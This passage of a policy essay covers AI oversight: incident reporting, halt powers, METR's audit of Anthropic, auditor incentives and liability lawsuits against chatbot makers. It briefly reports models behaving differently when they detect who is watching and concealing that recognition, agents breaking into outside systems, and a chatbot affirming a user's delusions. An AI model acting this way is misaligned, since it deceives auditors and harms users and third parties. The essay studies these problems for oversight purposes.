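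David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture. The term usually describes a regulator that has come to serve the industry it oversees. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks the large companies don't need to capture rules they created. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed in September that Amodei was asking to slow the AI race while Anthropic was winning it.

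The suspicion is reasonable, since competing laboratories do gain from a common rule and may want a weaker one than outsiders need. But a company that mainly wanted protection would ask Congress to override state laws and shield it from lawsuits. Amodei opposes a broad override and says that obeying the rules should not protect a company from liability. He also asks for a government power that could stop Anthropic's own training runs. Anthropic's lobbyists could still win favourable details in private talks with a new agency, so the agency should publish its drafts and records of its meetings, and its senior staff should wait some years before joining a laboratory.

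Sacks also argues that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that the approach fails for the many small custom models that businesses build. If the rules cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion and 4% for one with $500 million. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose their heaviest duties only above a revenue threshold, so start-ups have little to fear from them, though a company approaching the threshold has a reason to stay under it. The exemption also covers small developers that publish dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry most about systems that anyone can download and alter. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover dangerous models from small developers and exempt harmless ones, but somebody would have to test each model to know whether it meets the threshold. A government laboratory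 could do that free of charge for small firms.

### What to ask of governments

California and New York should widen their definitions of an incident to include any case in which a model enters an outside computer system without permission, whatever the damage. The laboratory should have to tell the system's owner within 24 hours of learning that its model was involved, and the state within 72 hours. The state office should publish the number of reports each quarter and how late they were. A fine of 1% of annual revenue for a missed deadline would be hard to ignore, unlike a fine of $1 million.

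Congress should pass a law that lets the government halt a model or a training run, to replace the improvised use of export controls. The Center for American Progress wants this power to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. A workable version might let the government stop a model for 30 days but require it to publish its reasons within five, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. The order should lapse if the government doesn't publish its reasons.

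These rules won't work unless the agency has people who can do the tests. Congress should fund about 40 technical posts at salaries that can compete with at least the lower end of the industry's. Every six months, the agency should report how many of these posts it has filled and what share of new frontier models it tested before release. If that share stays below 90% for a year, the law should transfer the testing to licensed outside bodies, paid for by the laboratories.

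Those testers need secure access to each model, including a version without its safeguards, and to records of how the laboratory uses it internally. They should work on the laboratory's own machines, with a log the laboratory cannot edit, because copying the weights to a government computer would give thieves a second target. The law must also specify what happens if the testers run out of time. Automatic approval after 30 days would let models through before an understaffed agency had finished testing them, while automatic refusal would let a hostile government block a company by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise is to approve a model automatically if it scores no higher on dangerous abilities than models already on sale, and to put any other model on hold, with the laboratory able to challenge the hold in court from day 31.

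## Independent auditors and standards bodies

Even a fully staffed government agency would test models mainly around their release, so someone would still have to check whether laboratories keep their promises the rest of the year. Legislators and some laboratories want private auditors to do this. How well this works will depend largely on who chooses the auditors, who pays them, and who decides what the public may read.

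### What each form of assurance can prove

Standards, evaluations, audits and certificates are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Suppose a hospital is considering an AI assistant that suggests drug doses. A standard is a written set of requirements, such as that fewer than one in 10,000 of the assistant's answers contain an invented dose. It doesn't show whether any product meets those requirements, but it gives buyers, sellers and inspectors the same target.

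If a standard allows an AI assistant to invent a dose in at most 1 of every 10,000 answers, and testers ask it 30,000 questions without finding an invented dose, they can be fairly confident that it meets the standard. An assistant exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through that many questions without an error. The result applies only to the version tested and to questions like those in the test.

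An audit compares a company's conduct or claims with a standard, a law or the company's own promises. Here the auditor would check whether the testers had used the version now on sale, whether their questions resembled the ones doctors ask, and whether the company had withheld the results of earlier tests that went badly.

A certificate is a signed statement that a product or an organisation met a standard on a given date. A hospital can use it instead of reading the audit, but it is only as reliable as the audit and the standard behind it. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, so a certified company could still sell an assistant that gives made-up drug doses.

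Auditors of the most capable models have few precise standards to work from. NIST, a federal standards institute, released a risk management framework in 2023, but it is voluntary. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California has told a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and a companion law requires anyone conducting AI audits to join a state register first. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors.

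### An audit from scope to sanction

The parties to an audit first have to agree on what it will cover. Suppose a laboratory has promised that staff will look within 24 hours at every alarm from the software that monitors its internal AI agents. An auditor who checks only that promise may find that the laboratory kept it perfectly, but never learn that the software misses most of what the agents do wrong.

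The auditor then needs access. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

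The strength of audit evidence depends on who selects it. If staff reviewed 5% of alarms too late, an auditor who draws 60 alarms at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one late case. If the laboratory picks the 60, it can leave out the late cases, so a clean result is almost no evidence that staff reviewed alarms on time.

An auditor may find that a claim is false, or only that the company has not shown it to be true. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR judged that the company's report did not adequately support the claim. Among other flaws, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests.

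AI developers may have a say in what auditors publish about their models. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR disclosed this arrangement, but readers cannot tell what the first draft contained.

Bad audit results should also have consequences. After its critical review in May, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, but as a private body it could not have forced the company to do so. A stronger arrangement would set a deadline for fixes, have the auditor check them, and let a regulator fine the company or suspend the model if the fixes had not worked.

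### Four arrangements in late 2026

Only one of the main American arrangements for outside audits is binding law, and its audits have not started.

| | What it involves | Timing | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois, SB 315** | Yearly independent audit of large frontier developers | Audits from January 1, 2028 | Law, signed July 6, 2026 |
| **White House accord** | Six companies each hire an external auditor | By December 31, 2026 | Voluntary |
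| **FRONTIER Act** | Independent audits of the largest companies' models | None until it passes | Bill in Congress |
| **California, Assure Act** | Independent auditors work inside laboratories | None until it passes | State bill |

The Illinois audit duty has the same $500 million revenue threshold as the main duties in California and New York, and its maximum fines match New York's, according to figures from the law firm Latham & Watkins. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments.

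The auditor checks whether the laboratory complies with a safety framework that the laboratory itself wrote. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists what each framework must address, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models. A laboratory therefore cannot leave out a required topic, but it can set itself an easy target within one. The audit would not normally cover a drug dose that a model made up, because the law concentrates on catastrophes. The ban on financial interests presumably covers shares in the laboratory but not the audit fee, since the laboratory hires the auditor.

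On December 3, the White House published deadlines for SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed an accord in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies must hire auditors by December 31 but have until January 31 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, so an auditor who starts on time may at first have no standards to audit against.

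OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its audits, the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. California's proposal would place independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models (PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026)). Companies will not have to admit the auditors unless the legislature passes the bill and the governor signs it.

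### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's latest work at Anthropic is the best available example of what an outsider with deep access can learn and how little of it they may be able to share. The team wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the feedback loop that Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to slow.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from August 12 to October 29. They held around fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that they saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models,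 and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The main evidence left in public is a combined benchmark score, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Readers who trust METR should therefore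 take a doubling seriously, but the published numbers alone do not rule out that the pace hardly changed.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, and a safety organisation might agree with it, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which reason led to any particular redaction. Redactions on this scale are avoidable. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except what it noted in the text. In the November assessment, METR could at least disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers knew how much they were taking on trust.

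The access was still valuable. Brinsa recounts that in August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version of the same report it thought it plausible that it had exceeded that factor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is closer to an audit because it tests the company's own claims. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

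Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. An auditor would need that sort of figure to confirm that a laboratory was keeping to an agreement to slow down.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report, but wants Congress to subpoena the company and read the full version. If officials read it privately, someone other than METR could check the reasoning without revealing the details to rivals.

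### A market for private regulators

If governments lack the expertise to inspect laboratories, they could pay or license others to supply it. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a complete system of this kind. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who was then also affiliated with OpenAI, and Jack Clark worked at Anthropic. Under their proposal, a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Companies must hire a licensed regulator but may choose which one. The regulator writes detailed rules, monitors its clients and penalises violations.

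Hadfield and Clark argue that legislators know too little to write technical rules, while industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to settle disputes about values, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster innovation. They propose that elected governments make those choices and private firms compete to find the cheapest way to carry them out. A private firm regulating banks might, for example, build software that automatically samples each bank's transactions.

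Since companies choose their regulator, however, the regulators may compete by being lenient. If two regulators each charge a laboratory $5 million a year, but the stricter one also causes delays that cost the laboratory $20 million, the laboratory will choose the lenient one. To discourage this, the scheme has the government withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the required outcome.

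Officials can judge a regulator by its results when the harm is common, as fraud is. If a payment company handles a million transactions a day, officials can tell within a day whether its systems let through 1,000 frauds or 2,000. This method fails for rare catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the yearly chance of a disaster among its clients at one in 1,000, and a lenient one lets it rise to one in 100. After ten years, the strict regulator would have a 99% chance of a clean record and the lenient one a 90% chance, so officials would usually see no difference between them until a disaster happened.

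Officials could test auditors directly by hiding 20 known faults in a test model and requiring each applicant to find at least 16. An auditor that typically finds 90% of faults would pass 96% of the time, while one that typically finds half would pass less than 1% of the time. The hidden faults would have to resemble real ones, which is hard when nobody knows what the next serious fault will look like.

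### An auditor with three possible clients

Ordinary auditors face the same temptation, and the small number of frontier laboratories makes it worse. A hypothetical firm has only three possible clients, all laboratories, and each pays it $4 million a year. The firm discovers that one of them has let its agents run unmonitored for months. If the firm reports this, it loses that client. If it keeps quiet and the truth comes out, it loses all three clients and $12 million a year. Financially, the firm does better to keep quiet if the chance of exposure is below one in three. If an honest report also has a 50% chance of driving away both other laboratories, reporting costs the firm an average of $8 million a year, and it does better to keep quiet if the chance of exposure is below two in three.

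An accounting firm with 300 equal clients would lose only one fee in 300 by reporting, so silence would pay only if the chance of exposure were below one in 300. Even that incentive does not guarantee that an auditor will report. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed because it signed off on Enron's accounts, as evidence that fraud can destroy an auditor. But Andersen had many other clients, and its fear of collapse did not prevent the failure. It also sold Enron consulting services, which gave it another reason to please the company.

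Refusing payment helps, but an unpaid auditor still depends on companies for future access. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect this access. One member of its team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Friendship can influence auditors as money does. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors among a laboratory's employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo is also right about access, since an auditor who never talks to staff will miss a great deal. The better remedy is to move auditors between laboratories every year or two.

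### Who should pay

When companies pay their own auditors, audits are quick to arrange and the client has a reason to make them work smoothly, but this arrangement creates the full three-client problem. In a pooled system, every laboratory would pay a levy based on its revenue and someone else would assign the auditors, so the firm in the example would lose nothing by reporting the unmonitored agents. If the laboratories controlled the pool, though, they could jointly choose lenient auditors, so a public body should make the assignments.

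The best evidence for paying auditors from a central pool comes from a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants ordinarily chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In the experimental group, researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so payment alone may not explain the result. Emissions are also easier to measure than an AI model's tendency to deceive.

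State-paid auditors don't need clients, and as officials they can read commercial secrets under a legal duty of confidentiality. But they answer to politicians, who could send the harshest inspectors to a laboratory they are feuding with, or skip inspections to win a technological race. For regular audits, it looks best to fund auditors through a levy and have a public body assign them, because neither the laboratory nor the current administration can then easily cut off an auditor's income. State inspectors would remain useful for emergencies and for evidence too sensitive to show a private firm.

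### Whether the tests keep up

An honest auditor can still be wrong if the tests are poor. In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. Krywko writes that the researchers changed the apparent user while keeping the task the same. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder for an auditor to detect.

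Chiodo proposes sampling what models do when they do not detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling random interactions does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem right, so auditors need both samples from real use and deliberate attempts to provoke problems.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, makes a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. She would rather see outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge whether the investigators are any good.

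This is a strong argument against certifying that a model is safe, but a much weaker one against auditing a laboratory's conduct. An auditor can find out whether staff responded to alarms, whether a thief could copy the weights, or whether the laboratory released a model before finishing its tests, all without a theory of how models deceive people.

Audits can also fall behind as AI development speeds up. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, they now change as much between yearly audits as they would have in two years at the old pace. Illinois's yearly audits may be frequent enough for checking security procedures, but a model's abilities need a new evaluation before each release.

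### Terms for auditors and those who appoint them

Every auditor should publish, with each finding, what it asked to see, what the company refused or redacted, and which conclusions rest on withheld evidence. It should not sell the company any other services, and its staff should wait two years before taking a job there. California could require all of this of auditors on its new register and remove any that don't comply, which would end their business in the state.

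Illinois has until January 2028 to change how its audits of AI laboratories work. The legislature should have auditors assigned at random from an approved list, rather than chosen by the laboratory, and paid from a levy. A second firm should repeat a tenth of the checks. The attorney general should receive the full, unredacted report, and an independent reviewer should settle disputes over what the public may read. If an audit finds a serious breach, the laboratory should have 60 days to fix it. After that, the fine should rise daily until the auditor confirms the fix.

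By January 31, 2027, the six companies in the White House accord should publish each auditor's name, the scope of the work and the date of the first public report. The federal government buys AI services, so it could refuse new contracts to any company that misses the January 31 deadline.

Standards bodies should turn general principles into tests with a stated pass mark, and revise those tests at least every six months. They should publish how each member voted, and laboratory employees should hold fewer than half the votes. If a body misses a revision, the legislature should let a public agency set an interim test, so that laboratories cannot benefit from the delay.

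## Courts and legal liability

A court can order a laboratory to compensate a patient injured by its model, whereas a regulator's fine goes to the treasury. The prospect of having to pay compensation may also make other companies more careful. Both effects depend on what the patient has to prove and on whether the laboratory can pay.

### One overdose under three legal rules

Suppose a hospital's doctors use a prescribing assistant that a software firm built on an AI laboratory's model. The assistant suggests ten times the correct dose, a tired doctor approves it, and the patient suffers lasting injury.

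To win a negligence claim, a patient injured by an AI system's dosing error must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused her injury through that failure. She will probably lose against the laboratory if it ran all the usual tests and the error occurs once in a million answers. She may have a stronger case against the hospital if it let doctors approve unusual doses without a second check.

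Under product liability, the court looks for a defect in the product, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning. A patient harmed by an overdose that an AI prescribing tool recommended doesn't have to show that anyone was careless, but in many American states she must show that a safer design was feasible. That is easy in this case, since the firm could have built in a maximum dose for each drug. It is harder to show that a general-purpose model is defective because it is bad at prescribing.

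Strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. Whoever carries out the activity pays for the harm that makes it dangerous, however careful they were and even if nothing was defective. If courts extended this rule to the most capable AI models, the patient would need to prove only that the model caused her injury and that a wrong dose is the sort of harm the rule is meant for, which the laboratory would dispute. (Lawyers often call product liability "strict" as well, because it does not require carelessness. The parents who brought *Raine v. OpenAI*, discussed below, use the word in that sense.)

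American claimants face a further obstacle because courts have typically treated standalone software as a service, which puts it outside product liability (Haykel, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, 2025). That may be changing. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Chambers, 2026) describes courts that now ask whether a particular feature works like a product component or a safety mechanism, rather than whether software in general is a product. A claim over a missing dose limit would fit that test well, since a dose limit is a safety mechanism.

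### Which company caused it

The wrong dose could have come from the laboratory's model, the firm's instructions to the model, or the hospital's settings. A civil court normally asks whether a defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If the evidence shows a 40% probability that the laboratory caused the error, 35% that the firm did and 25% that the hospital did, the patient loses against all three, although one of them certainly caused it.

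Courts sometimes relax this requirement. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards the same man, who could not show whose shot had hit his eye. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his. But both hunters had been careless, whereas two of the three organisations in the overdose case may have done nothing wrong.

If several parties clearly contributed to a harm, a jury can divide the blame. In August 2025 a jury assigned Tesla about a third of the responsibility for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system and assigned the rest to the driver. Haykel calls it the first American verdict against a maker of automated vehicles over such a crash. Companies that deploy a chatbot cannot easily shift the blame to the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada after its chatbot gave a grieving customer false information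 about a discount, finding the airline responsible for everything on its website. A California law passed in 2025, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation.

### What a company with $20 billion will pay for

Damages deter a company only to the extent that it expects to pay them. If an accident would cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. A precaution that halves that chance and costs $200 million a year would save society an expected $500 million a year, or $300 million after paying for the precaution.

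A company that can pay only $20 billion in damages would decline the precaution, because it would spend $200 million to reduce its own expected loss from $200 million a year to $100 million. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company stood to lose more than $40 billion. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. The threat of damages deters such a company too little.

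The company would also ignore a measure that made the accident less damaging. Limiting the damage to $30 billion would save society $700 million a year, but the company would lose its entire $20 billion either way.

Being able to pay damages also doesn't ensure that a company will take precautions, because victims don't always win their cases. A company that could pay the full $100 billion would still refuse the precaution if it expected to escape liability for more than 60% of such accidents. The patient's difficulty in proving who caused her overdose therefore weakens the incentive to prevent similar accidents.

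### The argument for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, that courts should treat the development of frontier AI like blasting or keeping a tiger. His premise is that people take more risks when others suffer the consequences, and he argues that negligence law overlooks the most important decision. After a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, it would ask whether a laboratory had run the standard tests, not whether it should have released the model.

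This gap matters because, according to Weil, nobody yet knows how to make these models reliably safe, so a laboratory can run the standard tests, follow best practice and still release something dangerous. He adds that laboratories understand their models better than regulators do. A rule that makes laboratories pay for any harm their models cause leaves the choice of precautions to the people who know most, and gives them a reason to choose well.

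It is debatable whether frontier AI counts as an abnormally dangerous activity subject to strict liability. Courts usually reserve this liability for uncommon activities, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. The best reply is that the relevant activity is training frontier models, which only a few companies do. Similarly, few firms blast with dynamite, although millions of people drive on the roads built that way.

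Weil's answer to the worry about innovation is less convincing. He expects developers and their customers to carry on at roughly the same pace as long as the benefits exceed the risks. That assumes the developer can collect most of the benefits. A diagnostic tool might be worth $10 billion to society, of which the developer earns $2 billion, and cause $3 billion of harm. Under strict liability the developer would withdraw it, and society would lose a net $7 billion. A legislature could subsidise such tools, but it would first have to identify them.

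Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a disaster that would bankrupt the company or stop the courts from functioning. He therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. In the example above, a $100 billion accident would leave $80 billion in damages unpaid. If there are ten near misses for every catastrophe, courts could add $8 billion to the damages for each near miss. The company's expected payments would rise to the full $1 billion a year, and a precaution that halved the risk of both kinds of accident would again be worth buying. With one near miss per catastrophe, the award would have to be $80 billion, which the company doesn't have. Weil concedes that his scheme fails if near misses are rare, and that the government might then have to approve models before release.

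American constitutional law is a more immediate problem because it limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If a near miss cost its victims $50 million, an extra $8 billion in punitive damages would be 160 times the compensation.

Some harms would not lead to liability even under Weil's rule. He gives election interference and misinformation as examples, because no single person would be entitled to sue. Junior writers whom thousands of firms decide not to hire would not be entitled to sue either.

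### Suits over self-harm

The chatbot lawsuits of the past two years mostly rely on product liability and negligence claims, and none appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

The first prominent case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. According to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), Character.AI replied that its chatbot's words were protected speech and that product liability does not apply to a service. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that helped bring the case, emphasises that Google and the founders remained defendants, because Garcia had alleged that Google gave the service significant help while knowing of its dangers. That part of the ruling matters for anyone harmed by a system that several companies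 share. Conway said only that she was not prepared to treat chatbot output as speech at that stage, though the group reads the ruling as a decision that such output is not protected speech.

No jury will test those claims, because the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also settled suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms that the court papers did not disclose (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026). The families may have received a fair sum, but other parents did not learn from the settlements whether the product was defective.

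Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Matthew also described Adam's conversations with ChatGPT to the Senate. The parents claim unsafe design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported having suicidal thoughts years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). Both points could be true without settling the case, since a product can contribute to a death that also had older causes.

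The litigation has moved slowly. In February 2026 a judge combined the Raines' suit with eleven others under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the court was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers six months later. OpenAI replaced its leading models several times in the meantime, so a verdict will concern a product that few people still use.

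### Suits over violence

In some cases the victim never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, and his estate sued in a federal one (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In April 2026 the federal judge refused to dismiss or pause his estate's suit because the state cases would not resolve every claim (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). This was a procedural ruling, not a finding that OpenAI did anything wrong.

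The largest group of suits concerns the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had closed her account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence, but did not tell the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack. By November, families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district had filed 41 suits, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). Many of the suits include claims that OpenAI was negligent and that it aided and abetted the shooting.

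The central question is whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for the shooter. On November 18 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the suits. It argued that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. The comparison with books seems weak on the duty to warn, because OpenAI's staff had reviewed this user's account, whereas a publisher does not know what a reader is planning.

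OpenAI also wants the cases moved to Canada. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), the company argues that the police, school officials, mental-health providers and much of the evidence on causation are there. That is a fair point, because a jury cannot judge how much a warning would have helped without knowing what the police already knew. The plaintiffs reply that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's rules could leave some families with very little compensation.

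The case also shows how liability can discourage companies from looking for danger. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's reviewers judged the threat credible and recommended calling the police, but that the company's public-relations side overruled them. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, denied that public relations played any part (Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Whoever is right, those reviews are now the plaintiffs' strongest evidence, and a cynical company might conclude that it should review fewer accounts and write less down. But lawsuits can also make companies disclose documents they would never publish. Chambers observes that even a defendant who wins may first have to hand over records of its design decisions and internal tests.

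States are also suing OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more attorneys general on October 14. Their main claim, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. They don't need to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death to show that the company misled customers. Iowa added a claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, citing the Hugging Face break-in. If it succeeds, it would cover a harm to outsiders that no customer could have complained about.

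In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The verdict suggests that jurors will be open to similar claims against AI companies.

### Did the companies change their products?

AI companies that have been sued say they have changed their products. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI listed safeguards it hoped to improve (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*), and it introduced parental controls a month later. After the first Tumbler Ridge suits, it said it had strengthened its safeguards and ChatGPT's responses to signs of distress.

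It is hard to tell how much of this the lawsuits caused. Regulators, senators and journalists were pressing the companies at the same time, and bad publicity alone can lead a company to change its product. In Haykel's example, Amazon quickly updated Alexa in 2021 after it suggested a dangerous electrical stunt to a child, apparently without anyone suing. A court order would be firmer evidence of a lawsuit's effect. The family of a 12-year-old injured at Tumbler Ridge is asking for an order requiring OpenAI to keep out users it has banned for violent misuse and to alert the police to real-world threats (WFTV).

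### New rules in Europe and proposals in America

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, which American courts are still debating. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Claimants must still show that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless. If a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

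Under the directive, the patient with the overdose could sue both the software firm and the laboratory that supplied a defective component, and recover the full amount from either. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm. Only people can claim under it, so a hospital that lost money in a cyberattack could not. It exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Unless a country removes the defence, a company can also avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, an argument that would appeal to the maker of a new model. In a country that misses the deadline for adopting the directive into national law, the patient generally couldn't rely on it against a private company until that law changed. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so claims based on negligence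 still depend on each country's own law.

The main proposals in the United States would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers that publish specified technical documents from many lawsuits over errors their AI makes when professionals use it. A patient harmed by such an error could still sue her doctor, but probably not the developer. Like the FRONTIER Act, both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends.

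Supporters of safe harbours argue that companies disclose more when they don't fear lawsuits. Haykel describes the bargain as a "carrot", with immunity in return for outside audits and openness. But immunity can also remove the incentive to take precautions. In the earlier calculation, if a $10 million audit bought full immunity, the company with $20 billion would pay for it, because it would no longer expect to lose $200 million a year. The $200 million precaution would then save it nothing. Immunity therefore makes sense only if the audit requires the precautions that damages would have encouraged. Auditors don't yet have standards good enough to do that.

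Haykel's other alternative is a fund that compensates victims regardless of fault. It would pay the patient quickly, without making her argue over causation. But it would do little to prevent the next overdose unless each company's contribution rose with the risk it created.

### What to ask of legislatures and courts

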